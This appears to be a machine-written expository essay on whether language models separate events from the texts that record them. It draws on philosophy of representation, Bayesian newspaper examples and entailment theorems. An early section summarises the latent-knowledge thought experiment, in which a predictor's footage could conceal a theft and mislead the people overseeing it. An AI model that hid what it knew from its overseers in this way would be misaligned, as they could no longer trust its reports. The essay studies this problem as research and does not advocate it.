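# Whether the line between the world and its recorder is well defined for text predictors

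## What "the world" and "the recorder" mean when the data are text

A text predictor is a computer model that takes a stretch of text and gives probabilities for what comes next. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start out as text predictors trained on trillions of words that people wrote, edited and published. Most of that text is about something, such as a war, a recipe or a football match. A predictor might learn to model the events themselves, or only the process by which people turn events into documents. AI safety researchers disagree about whether anyone can separate the two. The distinction comes from a thought experiment about a camera, where the two look easy to separate.

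### The vault and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The AI system that runs the machinery relies on a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record if the system took those actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose footage they would approve of. If the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal, the diamond may be there, or a thief may have left a fake, or taken the stone and put a screen in front of the lens. The predicted images are the same in each case, so the owner cannot tell from the output, however accurate it is, whether the diamond is safe.

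An accurate predictor must still take the theft into account somewhere. Christiano and colleagues show how, using a simplified predictor in the form of a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows for which depends on which. Some variables are high-level (whether the diamond is in the room) and some are low-level (the voltage on a wire). The predictor fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the actions, computes a joint probability distribution over all the rest, and reads the later footage off that. If it predicts a diamond on film because a robber will tamper with the camera, the distribution has to include the tampering. They grant that a real model would be messier, but they do not find the distinction itself difficult. In their view, people understand what it means for a camera not to show what is happening in a room, and such facts are "not philosophically fraught".

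The line between the world and its recorder seems clear for a camera filming a diamond in a vault. The diamond is on one side of the lens and the film is on the other, and the camera records the diamond without forming beliefs about it.

### A camera made of people and software

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the picture to language models. It defines a camera as any operation that maps the world to a distribution of data. For a language model, that operation runs from the world to what ends up on the internet, then through the scraping and filtering of web pages, and finally through tokenization, which cuts text into the words or pieces of words (tokens) that a model works on. "Recorder" is a plainer name for the camera, and it covers everything between an event and the training data, including people. On this account, a good predictor would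 need a model of both the world and the recorder, because the world reaches the data only through the recorder.

The definition affects how a model treats a prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. A user who types "City won the cup" may suppose that the model will continue as if City had won the cup. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the model conditions only on that sentence having appeared in the data, which they call an observation conditional. In the vault example, this amounts to conditioning on the camera showing a diamond, when one would have liked to condition on there being a diamond. Naming a source does not solve the problem, because a newspaper's web address at the top of an article is also text that somebody could have faked.

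They tested this informally with dates. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, tended to write from the standpoint of a person in the present even when they told it to produce a text from the future. A related model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if the date was later than 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. Their best guess was that such models treat a page dated 2050 as a present-day page that claims to be from 2050. They admit the evidence is thin. The effect appeared for some years and not others, and the model accepted a story about snow in New York in July as authentic. Still, the test illustrates how a date in a prompt can fail to make a model predict text from that date.

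### From a match to a token

Suppose that City beat Rovers 2–1, and that three newspapers, the Courier, the Herald and the Post, print the result. There are at least seven steps between the final whistle and a token in a training corpus, and any of them can introduce a difference between the text and what happened in the match.

| Link | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | A reporter watches from the stand | A pillar hides the deciding goal |
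| Believing | She takes the ball to have crossed the line | The referee disagrees and she misses the signal |
| Writing | She types up the result | She swaps the two scores |
| Editing | An editor cuts the piece and adds a headline | A narrow win becomes a rout |
| Publishing | The paper prints the story and puts it online | The paper corrects one version and forgets the other |
| Scraping | A crawler copies the web page | The crawler comes before the correction |
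| Filtering | Software drops, keeps or repeats the page | Of several near-identical stories one survives |

Some of the loss between believing and writing involves no error at all. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, model a speaker who intends a meaning M in a context C and produces an utterance U. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains for somebody who has only the utterance is a sum of two terms:

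H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the context is known, and the second is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. Suppose the headline "City win again" could equally well refer to either of two clubs called City. Local readers know which club is meant, so they have no uncertainty. A stranger lacks one bit of information, all of it in the second term, and no way of processing the headline will pick the right club more than half the time. Cheng and Cotterell prove bounds of this kind for any representation of an utterance, including the internal states of a perfect learner with infinite text. These bounds concern what the reporter meant, which may be false, rather than what happened in the match. Their "context" also includes surrounding text, so a predictor that has the whole page, with its dateline and league table,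 is better placed than one that has only the headline.

The Allen Institute for AI published the full recipe for its Olmo 3 models, including figures for scraping and filtering. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing duplicates cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. From each cluster of near-identical pages, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. If the Courier, the Herald and the Post had all run the same agency story, a single copy might well survive, and the corpus would no longer show that three papers carried it. A classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality, using sets of explanations and chatbot conversations as its examples of good text. In one illustrative setting, the bottom 40% of pages on a topic are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. None of these steps compares a page with the thing it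 is about. Other language models are also part of the recorder. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the 100 billion tokens in a later stage of training.

### What a predictor learns from, and how researchers look inside

*Next-token prediction* is the task on which a text predictor trains. A language model gives a probability to a whole sequence of tokens by multiplying the probability of the first by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end, as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains:

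P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in the corpus. After "City beat Rovers 2–" the model spreads its probability over the digits, and its training score depends on how much it gave to the digit on the page. If the Courier misprinted the result, the model is scored against the misprint. Learning about the match may still help it predict the digit. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says only that, with sufficiently diverse data, next-token prediction "may implicitly learn" models of actions, dynamics and interactions.

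A *latent variable* is a quantity that an observer does not observe directly but infers because it explains what the observer does observe. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) describes text as a compressed, indirect record whose tokens arise from hidden states of the world through a partly random process of observation. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Someone in the stand can observe the score of the match, but for a text predictor the score is latent, as are the reporter's belief about it and the editor's taste in headlines. The last two are hidden states of the recorder, so a model may have latent variables without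 having any for the match.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If a probe can use the activations to sort true statements from false ones, they contain information that distinguishes the two. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work that, without using true-or-false labels, found directions in activation space that recover information related to truth. Such a direction could represent what is true or what a careful newspaper would print, because the two coincide in most test sentences.

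A *base model* is trained only to predict text, and a *post-trained model* is trained further to act as an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, hold that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A character here is a persona, a cluster of traits that belong to a kind of author, which the model infers from a text and continues. Post-training may have favoured correct answers directly, so evidence from an assistant is hard to use when asking what text prediction alone supplies. Base models are not always free of assistant-style training data either. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training for Olmo 3.

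### Three meanings of "well defined"

The first question is whether there is a fact about which links in the chain belong to the event and which to the recorder. For the match, there seems to be. The goals happened on a pitch and the stories appeared on pages, and either could have been different while the other stayed the same. The line is less obvious for an article about how the Courier came to misprint the score, because there the reporter's slip is the event. And if simulating a writer requires a model of the writer's surroundings, as Hubinger and colleagues argue, the world and the recorder may be hard to separate even in principle.

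Even if the line exists, text may not determine where it lies. Suppose the only data are the Courier's headlines, and 60% of those that follow a City match announce a City win. City might win 60% of their matches, with the Courier always right. Or City might win half of them, with the Courier reporting 90% of the wins and announcing a false win after 30% of the other matches, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Match and report are distinct in both accounts, yet the headlines fit both equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when no two accounts that give it different values fit all possible data of that kind equally well, so City's winning rate is not identifiable from these headlines. Comparing the Courier with the Herald and the Post would add some information, but how much depends on whether the papers make their mistakes independently or copy from the same agency.

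Even if text does fix the line, because the archive of reports, corrections and league tables is so rich that only one account fits, a particular trained model may not represent it. The model may have learned that "2–1" tends to follow "City beat Rovers" without containing any quantity that stands for the match as opposed to the printed report. Hubinger and colleagues list "a loose collection of heuristics" among the things a language model could be, alongside the predictive model of the world that they find plausible. A model that does represent a recorder may also put the boundary somewhere unexpected. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a model with a specific, physical understanding of how its data came about from one that allows for arbitrary hypotheses, including that the data come from a simulation. Conversely, where text leaves several accounts open, training may select one of them,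 perhaps because it is simpler, and the model then represents a line that the text never fixed.

The distinction between the world and its recorder determines whether a predictor asked who won a match gives the winner or the name a newspaper would have printed. These are usually the same. Friedl and colleagues describe a case where the truth and the record differ, in which an AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports and the station's wind gauge jams at "no wind". If the system is scored against observations from a second station, a capable system stops repeating the report and estimates the wind from the other measurements. If it is scored against the jammed report, "no wind" remains the right answer. Ordinary text prediction is like the second case, because answers are scored only against the corpus. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from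 Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore want to separate "City won" from the communication act "the Courier wrote that City won", which can be true even if City lost. They note that a query about communication acts would "only tell us what a human would say". A predictor without this distinction would give the same answer to a query about the match as to one about the Courier, and the person asking couldn't tell from the answer that this had happened.

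## The case that the distinction collapses because writers are part of the world

Reporters, editors and web crawlers are as much a part of the world as the matches they record. A predictor that models them is therefore modelling the world, and it may make no sense to ask whether it models the world or its recorders. Four independent arguments support this conclusion, and each has a reply that refutes only part of it.

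### No privileged place to cut the chain

All seven steps from the match to the token happen in the world. The reporter's belief that City won is a state of her brain, her typing is a movement of her fingers, and the crawler's visit is a process on a server. Someone who wants the score will count her belief as part of the recorder, while a psychologist who studies how reporters form beliefs will count it as the event. Even Hubinger and colleagues, whose account relies on the camera, write that it should "just be another fact about the world".

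Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that makes this freedom of choice easy to see. W stands for the world and α for the observation function, the process that turns a state of the world into data. The network converts the data into activations by a function f₁, and these contain a model of some feature of the world if a simple probe g can read the feature off them, so that

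φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w of the world, where φ(w) is the value that the feature really has. One of their examples is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it tracked whether a review was favourable. Li and colleagues put the reviewers and their emotions in W, and the writing and collecting of reviews in α, which makes the neuron a model of the reviewer's feelings. One could just as well move the writing into W and leave only the collecting in α. The same neuron would then be a model of the tone of the text, although nothing about the network would have changed.

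*LLMs are world models*, an essay by a physicist, extends the argument with a thought experiment about an army of humanoid robots that walk around pushing, lifting and observing things. A model trained on their data would cover roughly Newtonian mechanics. It would miss quantum mechanics and the expansion of the universe, and it would be useless for macroeconomics or for advice on leaving a boyfriend. The essay concludes that human-scale physical surroundings and written thought are each only one part of the world, and that neither is uniquely real.

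The reply is that a vague boundary is still a boundary. Noon and midnight are different even though nobody can name the second when evening becomes night. If the Courier misprints a result, "the Courier wrote that City won" can be true when "City won" is false. Similarly, a hired reviewer who praises a kettle she dislikes separates the two readings of the neuron, because her text is positive but her feelings are negative. The physicist's slices don't remove the distinction either, since a match and its write-up can be equally real and still be two things.

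The argument does rule out a single line between the world and its recorder for the whole corpus. Where the line falls depends on which fact we choose to track, which is φ in the notation above. Everything between that fact and the data belongs to the recorder.

### Texts that make their own facts

Some texts are themselves events rather than reports of separate events. A judge who pronounces a defendant guilty thereby convicts the defendant. "I promise to pay you on Friday" creates the promise, and a statute creates the law. Philosophers call such utterances performative. A greeting also reports nothing, and the heroine of a novel has red hair only because the author wrote that she does.

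Figures from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) help estimate how much text is like this. The researchers had large language models label each page in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with one of 24 formats. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and used it to sort a corpus of 200 billion tokens. The shares below are theirs, while the middle column is a rough sort by each format's usual content.

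| Format | Is there an event apart from the text? | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Yes: the match, the fire, the vote | 9.0% |
| Nonfiction, knowledge articles, academic writing | Mostly yes | 12.9% |
| Personal blogs, comment sections | Yes for experiences, no for greetings and thanks | 31.2% |
| Product pages, organisations' news | Yes for a kettle's weight, no for the offer to sell it | 14.9% |
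| Tutorials, listicles | Partly: a recipe instructs, but whether the cake rises is a fact | 6.7% |
| Content listings | Yes, but it consists of other pages | 7.9% |
| Creative writing, legal notices | No | at most 5.4% |
| The other 11 formats, such as user reviews and spam | Mixed | 12.0–17.4% |

Creative writing and legal notices are not among the 11 largest formats, and the eleventh accounts for 2.7% of the corpus, so together they make up at most 5.4%. The argument therefore applies fully to perhaps a twentieth of web text. It does not apply to the roughly 22% that consists mainly of reports. About half of the corpus is mixed, and one would have to sort it sentence by sentence.

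These proportions depend on the recorder. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects pages for educational value, raises the combined share of news, nonfiction, knowledge articles and academic writing from 21.9% to 45.3%. A developer who filters this way gets a larger share of text for which the distinction matters. Adding a library of novels would reduce that share.

When a text makes its own facts, the chain loses only the part between an event and the writing, and the text is still printed, scraped and filtered. The judge's words create the conviction, but they do not make the defendant the killer, and the court's website can still print the wrong verdict. A pirated copy of the novel may get the heroine's hair color wrong.

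Novels also carry information about real people. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares BERT, an early Google language model that learned from novels as well as Wikipedia, with a version that learned from Wikipedia alone. The full model was better at predicting words such as "eyes", "know" and "want", and about half of a sample of its sentences contained dialogue. About half of the Wikipedia version's sentences read like the work of a "gentleman scientist" with an interest in state policy. The full model can't be right or wrong about characters who don't exist, but novelists draw on real people, who do know and want things.

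### Writers respond to their surroundings

Writers draw on the life around them, and Hubinger and colleagues use this fact to argue against the idea that a language model simulates one author at a time and nothing else. They say that human behaviour is not well defined without an environment, and that what people choose to write depends strongly on their environment. To predict the Courier's report well, a predictor needs to represent the match, the league and the paper's readers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds a strong form of this view. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes him calling text "a projection of the world" and saying that a network that learns to predict text learns about people and their hopes.

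Hubinger and colleagues expect a predictor to represent writers' immediate surroundings in the most detail, and matters with little causal connection to them in less, because modelling more of the world brings diminishing returns in accuracy. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* predicts that the kind of information matters instead of its distance from the writer. Models that learn from text should be stronger on abstract, relational and causal matters and weaker on precise quantities and on perception. The two predictions can conflict. For example, the flight of the ball is as close to the reporter as anything in the stadium, but she will write that the shot "curled in" without giving its speed or angle.

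All this shows that writing depends on the world, but not that a model of writers and a model of the world are the same thing. The gradient counts against that. A predictor could have a detailed model of the reporter and a sketchy one of the match, which would be impossible if the two were one model.

A perfect text predictor needs only the facts about the world that affect the probability of some text. Let P(x | w) be the probability of a text x when the world is in state w. If two states w and w′ give the same probability to every possible text, a predictor can treat them as one and still predict perfectly. Suppose the ball brushed a defender's bootlace on its way in for City's second goal, and nobody noticed or ever will. The contact is a fact about the world, but no text depends on it, so perfect prediction does not require it.

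A record can depend on the world far more strongly than this and still not be identical to it. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that change step by step according to a smooth rule. If n numbers describe the state of such a system, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings from one instrument are generally enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth distortion. For a system described by three numbers, that means seven readings. The readings are then a complete record of the system's state, but they are still separate from the system, which would carry on if somebody unplugged the instrument. Newspapers are much messier than such an instrument, so the theorem does not establish that text allows this kind of reconstruction.

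In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that a model could hardly emulate trillions of tokens of internet text without building a world model. Sutton disagrees. He says that language models mimic "things that have a model of the world: people", and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. His view contradicts the collapse, because it draws a sharp line between the world and its recorders and puts the predictor wholly on the recorders' side.

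Sutton is right that predicting what people will say is different from predicting what will happen, but the two are hard to keep apart when what people say depends on what happens. To give probabilities for Sunday's headline from Saturday's team news, a predictor has to forecast the match as well as how the headline writer will report it. When Patel objects that next-token prediction is a prediction about what comes next, Sutton answers that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will give it in response. His answer fits a chatbot in conversation better than a base model in training, where the next token is usually one that somebody wrote.

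### Reports that change what happens next

Suppose that on Monday the Courier reports, wrongly, that City will sell their striker. Fans protest, the striker takes offence, and by Friday the club has sold him. The other papers report the sale on Saturday. Here the recorder, the Courier, helped cause the sale, unlike a camera that only films.

One version of Li and colleagues' definition rules this out. They treat the world as a computing machine with a paper tape, and the observation function reads that tape and writes its results on a separate one. But people write their texts on the world's tape, where other people read and act on them.

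Language is one case where the thing recorded seems to consist of the record. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, follows the linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as the totality of what people say and write and regarded its rules as frequent patterns. On this view, errors that become frequent enough become the norm. The Classical Latin word for eighteen meant "two from twenty". Speakers replaced it with a form that followed the pattern of the smaller numbers and survives in the Italian *diciotto*, "ten and eight". If Mańczak was right, correct usage depends only on what people say and write.

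Language models now also contribute to the loop. A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues observes that people who use ChatGPT pick up its style, and that later versions will learn from earlier conversations. In a reply to another reader, Hubinger lists cases where a model could improve its predictions by understanding its own situation, including when its own output appears in its training data.

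Dating the events removes most of the circularity. Monday's report led to Friday's sale, which led to Saturday's reports. These are separate variables, and none of them causes itself. Describing what happened even requires the distinction, because the Courier's story was false when it appeared and then helped cause the sale. Usage is a harder case, because the fact being recorded is the whole body of texts. But one page with an odd spelling is still distinct from the fact that most writers spell the word differently.

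The loop does rule out a recorder that is a fixed function from the world to the data, because earlier texts are part of the world that produces later ones. It also makes a predictor's task harder. Many documents carry no reliable date, and Hubinger and colleagues treat the time when somebody collected a text as another hidden variable for the model to estimate. A predictor that cannot infer that the Courier's story predates the sale may treat it as an accurate report.

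### What a predictor is a model of

The match and the report could be distinct even if there were no fact about which of them a predictor models. Several writers hold that there is such a fact, and that predictors model text. Borchmann calls language "a self-contained universe of texts" and thinks it misguided to demand that a language model connect to physical reality. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, discuss Veres's proposal to rename language models "corpus models", on the ground that their data are all they have to learn from. Like Sutton, these writers accept the line between the world and its recorder and place the predictor on one side of it.

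Resemblance is not enough to make one thing a model of another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) explains. Any two things resemble each other in some respect. Resemblance also usually runs both ways, but a photograph can represent a cracked aeroplane wing without the wing representing the photograph. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him. By the same reasoning, a pattern of activations that matches the season's results is not yet a model of the season, and it matches the sports pages just as well.

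On the philosopher Ronald Giere's account, a model represents a target when somebody uses it to do so, for some purpose, by claiming that the two are alike in certain respects. The same predictor could then be a model of football for a gambler and a model of newspapers for a media historian. Ladyman and Nefdt are similarly permissive. Cosmologists fit statistical models to data from telescopes, and they argue that it would be wrong to deny that these are models of the universe. Likewise, they argue, a model of a corpus can be a model of the language the corpus comes from. They leave open whether it also captures anything beyond language.

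The record and the world remain separate targets even if a predictor could be modeling either. Any account of representation has to allow for misrepresentation, and whether a prediction counts as one can depend on the target. A predictor that reproduces the Courier's misprint models the Courier accurately but not the match. An accurate model of the record can also be wrong about what produced it. Ladyman and Nefdt point out that Tycho Brahe's astronomy, in which the Sun circles the Earth, was as accurate as that of Copernicus.

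If users determine what a predictor is a model of, as Giere's account holds, then nothing inside the predictor does, and the account does not explain what a trained model represents internally. An explanation that does not depend on users might appeal to the causes of a text, but it would have to specify which of those many causes the representation is about.

The commenter who pointed to ChatGPT's influence on its users also doubts that a predictor has any concept of a recorder. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that predicts what a scraper will collect, and they seem to the commenter to assume that the model has concepts of measurement and scraping. Nothing guarantees that it does, and the commenter thinks developers would have to build these concepts in or teach them. The objection is fair against anyone who infers from accurate prediction alone that a model has these concepts.

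A system can track a quantity without having a concept of it. Ladyman and Nefdt cite the thermometer, which gave precise and reliable readings decades before anyone had a successful theory of temperature. A predictor that gives typing errors a higher probability on forum pages than in newspapers is sensitive to a property of the recorder, whether or not the predictor has anything like a concept of an editor. Hubinger and colleagues are "quite uncertain" how a model gets from its understanding of the world to its predictions. They expect researchers to find out by looking inside models, not by theoretical analysis.

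## The case that a good predictor separates events from reports

A newspaper report is part of the world, but it is also evidence about another part of it, and a predictor that uses it as evidence will do better on the next report. When three papers print that City won, they usually agree because City did win, which makes the match a common cause of the three reports. So a predictor can benefit from distinguishing the match from its reports, even though it never sees the match and training scores it only on words.

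### Three papers and one match

Suppose that City win half their matches and lose the rest, and that the Courier, the Herald and the Post each report the result correctly nine times in ten. Given the result, a mistake at one paper makes a mistake at another no more likely. Before reading anything, a predictor should give a City win a probability of 0.5. Then the Courier reports a win. It is nine times as likely to do so after a win as after a defeat, so the probability of a win rises to 0.9. The Herald will report a win if City won and the Herald is right, or if City lost and the Herald is wrong:

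P(Herald reports a win) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the Herald does report a win, the two reports together give

P(City won) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.405 / 0.41 ≈ 0.988

and for the Post,

P(Post reports a win) = 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

A predictor that treats the papers as unrelated stays at 0.5 throughout, which raises its training loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what came next, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. This predictor's loss is 1 bit per paper, or 3 bits per match. A predictor that connects the papers through the match has an average loss of 1 bit for the Courier, 0.68 for the Herald and 0.59 for the Post, a total of 2.27. It does worse than the first predictor when the papers disagree (4.47 bits), but they disagree after only 27% of matches. After the other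 73%, its loss is 1.45 bits.

The predictor can estimate how reliable the papers are from how often they agree. Two of them agree after 82% of matches. If each is right with probability a, then a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82, so a is either 0.9 or 0.1. Agreement alone cannot rule out 0.1, which would mean the papers are nearly always wrong.

A predictor could also reach 2.27 bits without a variable for the match, by memorizing how often each combination of reports occurs. For three papers, that takes seven numbers. A model with a variable for the match also needs seven if each paper has its own error rates after wins and after defeats: one for City's winning rate and two per paper. With ten papers, memorizing the combinations takes 1,023 numbers, and the model with the variable needs 21. A predictor with limited room and data therefore benefits from having a variable for the match.

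The separation is easiest to see when the papers disagree. Suppose that the Courier reports a defeat, while the Herald and the Post report a win. The probability that City won is 0.9, so a fourth paper of the same quality should report a win with probability 0.82. The Courier's weekly round-up, which reprints its own stories, should report a defeat. To get both right, a predictor has to keep track of what happened and of what the Courier printed, and it has to use the right one in each place. (If all three papers had copied one agency, their agreement would point to the agency's dispatch and not to the match.)

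*Why We Need World Models for AGI* calls the general version of this inference Latent Dynamics Inference, in which a learner works backwards from a text x to the probable hidden states s behind it, P(s | x). The essay contrasts this with learning only how pieces of language relate to one another.

In the newspaper example, each report of a win multiplies the odds of a win by nine, and each report of a defeat divides them by nine. The predictor can therefore get every probability right by keeping a tally of reported wins minus reported defeats. That tally could be called an estimate of the result or a summary of the reports, so the contrast between the two is not sharp here. The second description is harder to defend when some newspapers are more accurate than others, because the tally then needs weights. A newspaper that is right 60% of the time should count for less than a fifth as much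 as one that is right 90% of the time, and each newspaper's weight depends on how closely its reports follow the result.

Good predictions do not show that a model has formed such a tally, let alone a variable for the match. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) compares predictors that work directly from the history of observations, "leaky" predictors that form an internal state but can still consult the history, and predictors that must pass everything through the state. A leaky predictor can bypass its internal state, so its accuracy does not ensure that the state is informative. An ordinary language model can likewise look back at the Courier's and the Herald's reports when it predicts the Post's. A stricter test would hide both reports after the model had read them and check whether it could still predict the Post's from what it had retained.

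### The frog, the fly and the retina

Philosophers who study how mental states come to be about things have a similar problem with animals. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving objects, most of which are flies. A state in its brain sets off the snap, and that state could be about the fly, about a small dark moving thing, or about a pattern on the frog's retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two puzzles here. A fly and a small dark moving thing are the same object under two descriptions. The fly and the retinal pattern are different links in a causal chain, and the question of why a state should be about the distant one is the problem of distal content. The match and the newspaper report are likewise different links. (Football has the other puzzle too: a state could be about City scoring more goals or about the referee awarding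 them the win.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that we can't identify what a state is about simply by asking what causes it under normal conditions, because more than one thing does. When someone sees a dog in good light and at a sensible distance, the dog and its image on the retina both cause the state. Similarly, on a day when the Courier gets everything right, the match and the Courier's story both help cause whatever the predictor computes.

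Fred Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" uses bacteria to illustrate the problem. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that respond to the Earth's field and guide them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have misfired if their function is to indicate safe sediment, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate magnetic north, and nothing about the bacterium settles which function they have. A predictor trained only on the Courier would be in the same position.

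Dretske answered this problem by adding a second route to the same internal state. Garson explains the reasoning in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* Suppose that an animal can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and that either produces the same internal state. The state is about the snake, because only the snake is common to both routes. It isn't about the image or the sound, because each can produce the state without the other. For a predictor that has read three papers' reports of a match, the match plays the role of the snake.

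One objection is that the state could be about "this image or that sound", or here, "a win in the Courier, the Herald or the Post". Dretske answered that some animals can learn new signs. A kangaroo rat that learns to recognise rattlesnakes by smell has added a third sign to its list and may add more, so no fixed list captures what the state is about over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that philosophers still dispute whether this works, since the list is finite at any given moment. Garson defends an amended version, in which the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever signs the rat comes to use through learning, rather than to a particular list.

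Language models have something like this openness. A fan's message that reads "three points and a hoarse voice" can change a model's predictions much as a headline reporting the win would, even if no such sentence appeared in training. If a prompt also shows that an unfamiliar blog has matched the papers on nine results out of ten, a capable model can start to treat the blog as a source. It is debatable whether this is learning in Dretske's sense, since the model's weights stay the same. But because the model can use these other sources, "a win in the Courier, the Herald or the Post" is a poor description of what it responds to.

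The philosopher Peter Schulte would choose the least disjunctive cause, but Garson objects that Schulte adds this condition only to get the right answer. Probability gives a less arbitrary reason for choosing the match. Once the predictor has the result, the Herald's report gives it no further help in predicting the Post's, and nothing else in the example has this effect. City's good form also contributes to all three reports, but somebody who knows only that City are in good form can still learn about the Post's report from the Herald's. The criterion can also locate the boundary between event and recorder, which is where the causal routes to the different reports divide. If all three reporters took the result from the scoreboard, the boundary would be at the scoreboard, and a predictor would have no statistical reason to model what caused the score shown there unless some other text came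 from a spectator who had watched the goals.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state is about depends largely on how an animal uses it. The state that guides a frog's tongue is about food because the frog needs food, not retinal images, to survive. The theory gives less clear support for the claim that a text predictor's states are about events, because the predictor succeeds by matching printed words. If the Post misprints the result of a game, a predictor that had the result right still predicts the wrong words. But the game still explains why a state formed from the Courier's report helps predict the Post's, since both papers covered it.

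Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that models trained only on text have no beliefs. Their reason is that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas an internal state of such a model is defective only if it leads to poor predictions of the text. Even if the model represents the world because that is the most efficient way to learn the text, a simpler, inaccurate representation that predicted the text equally well would not be defective. They think further training can change this if human raters reward truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of the states' purpose.

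This is a good argument against calling the predictor's estimate of the match a belief. It doesn't refute the common-cause argument, because a quantity can track the result of a match, and be distinct from every quantity that tracks the reports, whatever standard we judge it by. But it weakens any inference from "the model represents the match" to "the model will be right about the match", since training corrects an error about the match only when the error makes the model's text predictions worse.

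### What can be recovered from the way people write

The newspaper example relies on several reports of one event. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, show that even the order of an individual writer's sentences carries information that none of them states. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, as "City won 2–1" entails "City won". The paper's theorems show how to infer entailment from the probabilities of an ideal language model, which has the exact probability of every text.

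In the set-up, each speaker has a state w that settles which sentences are true, and produces a text with probability p(text | w). The model never has access to w. It has only the average over speakers,

p(text) = Σ p(w) · p(text | w)

where every state has some positive probability. In the simplest case, speakers pick at random among the sentences that are true in their state, with stopping as one more option. Then x entails y exactly when

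p(x, y) = p(x, x)

In other words, after x, a speaker is as likely to add y as to repeat x. Suppose that a third of speakers believe City won 2–1, a third believe they won 3–0 and a third believe they lost, and that the only sentences are "City won 2–1", "City won" and "City lost". Only the first group can produce the text "City won 2–1. City won." They have three options at each step, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.037. "City won 2–1" twice has the same probability, so "City won 2–1" entails "City won". In the other direction, "City won. City won 2–1." also has a probability of 0.037, but "City won" twice has a probability of 0.120, because speakers who believe City won 3–0 can also produce it. These probabilities differ, so "City won" does not entail "City won 2–1".

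People do not choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem uses more realistic speakers, whom Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen call Gricean after the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers weigh the information a text gives a listener against the cost of producing it:

p(text | w) ∝ exp(α · information − cost)

where α sets how much information matters. The listener absorbs everything at once, so saying what already follows adds nothing. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

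p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

Each side compares adding y with stopping. If x entails y, then y adds no information after x, just as it adds none after itself. Only the effort of saying y then affects the two ratios, so they are equal.

The amount of data this test needs is a serious obstacle to using it in practice. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that applying it to four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of texts that are not in its training data, but the test depends on oddities such as the same sentence twice in a row. These are so rare that a model can estimate their probability badly and still have a low overall loss. In a small artificial language with three possible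 states and seven utterances, even a simple model that used three utterances at a time separated entailed pairs from the rest better than raw counts did.

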